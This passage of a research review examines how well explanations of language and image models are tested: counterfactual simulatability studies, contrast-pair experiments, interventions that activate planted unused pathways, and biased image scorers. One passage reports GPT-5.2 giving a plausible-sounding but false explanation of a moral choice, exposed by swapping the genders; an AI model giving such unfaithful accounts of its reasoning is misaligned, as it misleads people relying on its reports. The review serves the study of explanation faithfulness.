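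For image generators, the nearest equivalent is a test in which *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles. When the model drew a red triangle, the colour could only have come from the red circles. This is a clear test of a method for finding influential training images, but it doesn't test whether suppressing a unit or changing a word identifies the right cause in a full-sized model.

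### Predicting what the model will do next

An explanation that correctly describes what a model responds to should help people predict the model's outputs on new inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability and measures it by precision, which is how often the predictions are right, and generality, which is how varied the inputs covered by the explanation are. For example, if a model answers that dolphins swim and its explanation is that all aquatic animals do, we would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation led us to a wrong prediction, even though the original answer was correct.

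Luss and colleagues note that earlier studies of contrastive explanations for classifiers asked people to predict the class. They decided against an equivalent test for CELL, arguing that people cannot predict a language model's response, and used another language model as a judge instead.

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a response, but the test doesn't require it. A researcher could show someone the pair in which "right-wing conservatism" became "conservatism", then present a new edit and ask whether the resulting response will contradict the original. CELL's scoring function could supply the correct answer.

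*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) broke each explanation into separate points and checked how many appeared in the model's output for a new input. For news summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, 81 to 89% did, depending on how the researchers obtained the explanation, compared with only 51 to 59% for medical advice. The summary figures probably overstate how much the explanations help people predict the output, because the study had no comparison without explanations, and most people would guess that a news summary will mention the main event.

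Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did include this comparison. Five language models predicted how another model would answer a slightly different question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. The score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 30% of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' explanations of their own answers removed 11 to 37% of the errors.

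However, between 5 and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers created a contrast pair by swapping the men and women, it swerved, which showed that its reasonable-sounding explanation was false.

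All these questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, had two possible answers, so the language models were acting as classifiers. The results may not apply to stories or pictures, where an explanation could correctly predict one feature of the output and miss many others.

Most studies of this kind test explanations that a model writes about itself. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, also tested a method that perturbs the input, as gSMILE does, to find the parts that matter most. A language model predicted how three others would answer a second question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

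| Explanation shown | Llama 3 (8B) | Mistral (7B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Model's justification, written after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

This is discouraging for methods that return single words, as PCE-1 usually does. A contrast pair might do better because it shows the whole prompt and how the output changed, but this experiment doesn't show whether it does.

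When the predictor saw Llama's reasoning but had to predict one of the other models, accuracy still rose by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the gain from Llama's reasoning therefore seems to come from information about the passage that would help predict any model. Every prediction test should include this control, because an explanation of one model shouldn't help nearly as much in predicting another.

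### Learning from thousands of contrast pairs

The study by Karvonen and colleagues comes closest to testing contrast pairs themselves. Their program, CHIVE, searches a model's responses for something unexpected, edits the prompt to find out what caused it, and collects 30 new responses to each edited prompt. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 was explaining a function that takes two numbers called "max" and "min". For the inputs 10 and 2, it gave the range of results as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the two numbers "a" and "b".

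The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed it by no more than 15. Since they compared 30 responses with the edit to 30 without it, chance would rarely produce a change of 50 points. CHIVE also writes a general explanation of each behaviour, but the researchers relied only on the measured results because many of these explanations probably miss part of the cause.

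Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims with and without three tools for reading the target model's internal values: sparse autoencoders, a model that describes the values in words, and a model that answers questions about them. None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The written descriptions stated a cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that worked.

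This result doesn't apply to activation patching or suppressing features. The researchers excluded interventions because changing the model or prompt comes close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor is supposed to predict.

A second experiment is more encouraging for contrast pairs. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the results of CHIVE's edits to their own prompts. Both became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, including edits to prompts from a different source and the removal of planted cues, so the results of individual edits contain patterns that apply more widely. But the trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8, which read the conversation but did not have this training. The researchers had removed unstable cases, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit, so the test covers behaviour with a fairly clear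 cause.

### When an intervention wakes an unused pathway

Interventions on a model's internal parts can also mislead, because they can produce the expected output by a route that the model never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that swapping individual values will almost always produce some unnatural states. Suppose a layer has two values, and its normal states fill a circle of radius 1. One run gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first value from the first run with the second value from the second run gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. The only shapes that avoid this are boxes whose sides line up with the axes, which is the same condition as modularity.

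The paper also constructs a small network in which such a state gives a misleading result. The network adds up three hidden units and answers A if the total is above zero, and B otherwise. The third unit is inactive for every normal input. To change an answer from B to A, a researcher adds the average difference between the two classes to the previous layer. For one of the B inputs, this works only because it activates the third unit, while the two units that normally signal A stay at zero. The researcher would see the network answer A and wrongly conclude that it had used its normal method.

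An unnatural state can also have an effect that appears only when the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a signal from elsewhere normally has to exceed 1 to produce a third answer, C, but after the intervention 0.75 is enough. A test with a weak signal would not reveal this change, so it could be easier to miss than the side effects that appeared directly in the text after the Louvre edit.

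The proposed remedy penalises unnatural states during the search for an intervention. The penalty measures the distance between the altered state and the average of normal states that have the intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to normal ones without making the intervention less accurate. In simulated data, interventions found with a penalty of this kind also worked better on new classes. The paper acknowledges that closer states don't guarantee that the model reaches its output by its normal route.

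*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* confirms that distance is a poor guide. It plants hidden pathways in four language models, ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt but can respond to an intervention. Switching them off shows whether an intervention depended on them. In one task, the model should continue the prompt "The king from Paris said that" with "he", and a successful intervention changes this to "she".

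On the pronoun task, two standard measures of distance from normal states did worse than chance at detecting successes that came through a planted pathway. Their AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, so these false successes tended to be scored as closer to normal than the genuine ones.

A better test repeats the intervention while keeping each neuron in the later layers within the range it has in normal runs that give the same answer. If the effect disappears, it depended on abnormal activity. This test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that push individual neurons outside their usual range or use normally silent neurons. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, with an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

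Methods that search for the best intervention were especially likely to go wrong. When the planted pathways were of the more visible kinds, 81–100% of the search's successes on the pronoun task worked mainly through them. On GPT-2, a penalty for abnormal activity in later layers cut this share from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the intervention's success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When the researchers barred the search from the parts of the model that actually carried the information, the penalty made false successes less common, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still worked mainly through the planted pathways. We already have reason to doubt that a successful edit shows where a model stores something. These results suggest that a successful intervention found by an optimiser may not show how the model normally works either.

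The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. When the researchers copied activations between runs or used other standard interventions, at most 0.8% of the successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. In models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94% of the false successes that came through visible pathways, so it would probably have detected many of these in unmodified models. It caught at most 2.6% of those that came through abnormal combinations, so these could be common in unmodified models and go undetected.

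The models in these tests chose between two words, and it isn't clear how to run the same check on a picture, which has no single answer to match. Still, the FLUX experiments that multiplied a feature by −60 or −80 would be good candidates for it. If the cat disappeared even when the later neurons were kept within their normal ranges, we could be more confident that the feature normally helps to draw cats.

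### When the scorer prefers a typical picture

Even a perfect intervention can produce a bad explanation if an automatic scorer rates the result incorrectly. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested whether scorers rate pictures that look typical above pictures that match the prompt. Its benchmark, ProtoBias, contains 45,400 pairs of generated images. One prompt describes an animal by a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat and depicts the branch incorrectly. A scorer passes if it gives the cockroach picture the higher score.

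Other pairs involve objects, such as a golf cart and a car, or people who fit or don't fit common social associations. The two sets of images had almost identical scores for visual quality, so poor quality doesn't explain the results. This table shows how often people and various scorers preferred the correct picture, as a percentage of 900 pairs:

| Judge | Animals | Objects | People |
|---|---|---|---|
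| Majority of human annotators | 91 | 82 | 86 |
| CLIPScore (similarity of embeddings) | 25 | 32 | 28 |
| ImageReward (trained on human preferences) | 52 | 62 | 48 |
| VQAScore (based on answering questions about the image) | 51 | 55 | 47 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 54 | 51 |
| ProtoScore (trained on ProtoBias) | 95 | 98 | 91 |

CLIPScore did far worse than chance, which is good evidence that it tended to score the typical picture higher. The figures for GPT-5 are harder to interpret because the benchmark counts a tie as a failure. If GPT-5 missed the extra branch and gave both pictures full marks, it would fail without scoring the cat higher.

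ProtoScore, the researchers' own proposed solution, beats the human annotators in all three categories. This result is suspicious because the correct picture is always the less typical one, so a scorer could do very well by learning to prefer unusual pictures. That would also explain why ProtoScore's choices agree only weakly with people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 to 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Roy and colleagues describe ProtoScore as a first step, not a general replacement for other scorers.

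A score that favors typical pictures could distort the comparison in a contrast pair in either direction. Suppose the prompt is "a person mending a net beside exactly one gull", and the baseline output shows an old man with a white beard and one gull. Suppressing a feature turns him into a young woman without changing the gull. Both pictures match the prompt, but the score might fall from 0.30 to 0.26 because the woman looks less like a typical net-mender. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the feature helps the model follow the prompt. If another intervention added a second gull but also gave the man a fisherman's cap, the score might stay at 0.30, and the experimenter would miss the error.

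Averaging over many seeds wouldn't remove a scorer's bias, because the bias shifts every pair the same way. A search over perturbations would make the problem worse by selecting those that exploit the bias. Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion relied on CLIPScore, so some of the layers that appeared to restore a picture may instead have produced a more typical one. People checked only some of those results. It would be safer to ask the scorer a narrow question, such as how many gulls are in the picture, and to have people check a random sample of the answers.

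### What people learn from the examples

Explanations are meant to inform people, so we should also test what people learn from them. There is little evidence of this kind for contrast pairs and prototypes from generators. Luss and colleagues used a language model as a judge partly because human evaluation is expensive. In the pilot study by Kim and colleagues, prototypes and criticisms helped people reason about a dataset, which is easier than understanding a model trained on it.

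A user study of written explanations suggests that an explanation could make people more confident in their predictions about a model without making those predictions much more accurate. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants first saw its answer to a related question and made a prediction, then saw its explanation and predicted again. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct answers out of 700 that could be due to chance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from having a second look at the question.

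The participants' comments help explain this. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but misled participants when they contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to the next answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. A striking contrast pair could mislead people in the same way, by drawing attention to a difference that won't recur.

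Language models are a poor substitute for people in these tests, so a finding that explanations help a model doesn't show that they help people. In the same study, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The models probably differed from people partly because they could decline to guess, while people had to choose. But on the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

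Prototypes are useful explanations only if people and models group pictures for the same reasons. A model may group two pictures of birds because both have a bright sky, while most people would assume it grouped them because both show birds. Kong and Chaudhuri found something similar in a VAE trained on small photographs, where the most influential images tended to be very bright or high-contrast, regardless of what they showed.

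In ProtoBias, CLIPScore and people chose which picture in a pair matched a prompt. On pictures of animals, CLIPScore agreed with people no more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.001), while people agreed with each other well (0.705). ProtoBias uses deliberately difficult pairs, so agreement on ordinary pictures should be higher. The result still matters here because many methods use CLIP or similar embeddings to group images or decide which ones are close.

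Researchers can test a viewer's interpretation of a prototype with another perturbation. If viewers think a group is about birds, researchers can replace only the bird in one copy of a picture, darken only the sky in another, and check which copy no longer belongs to the group.
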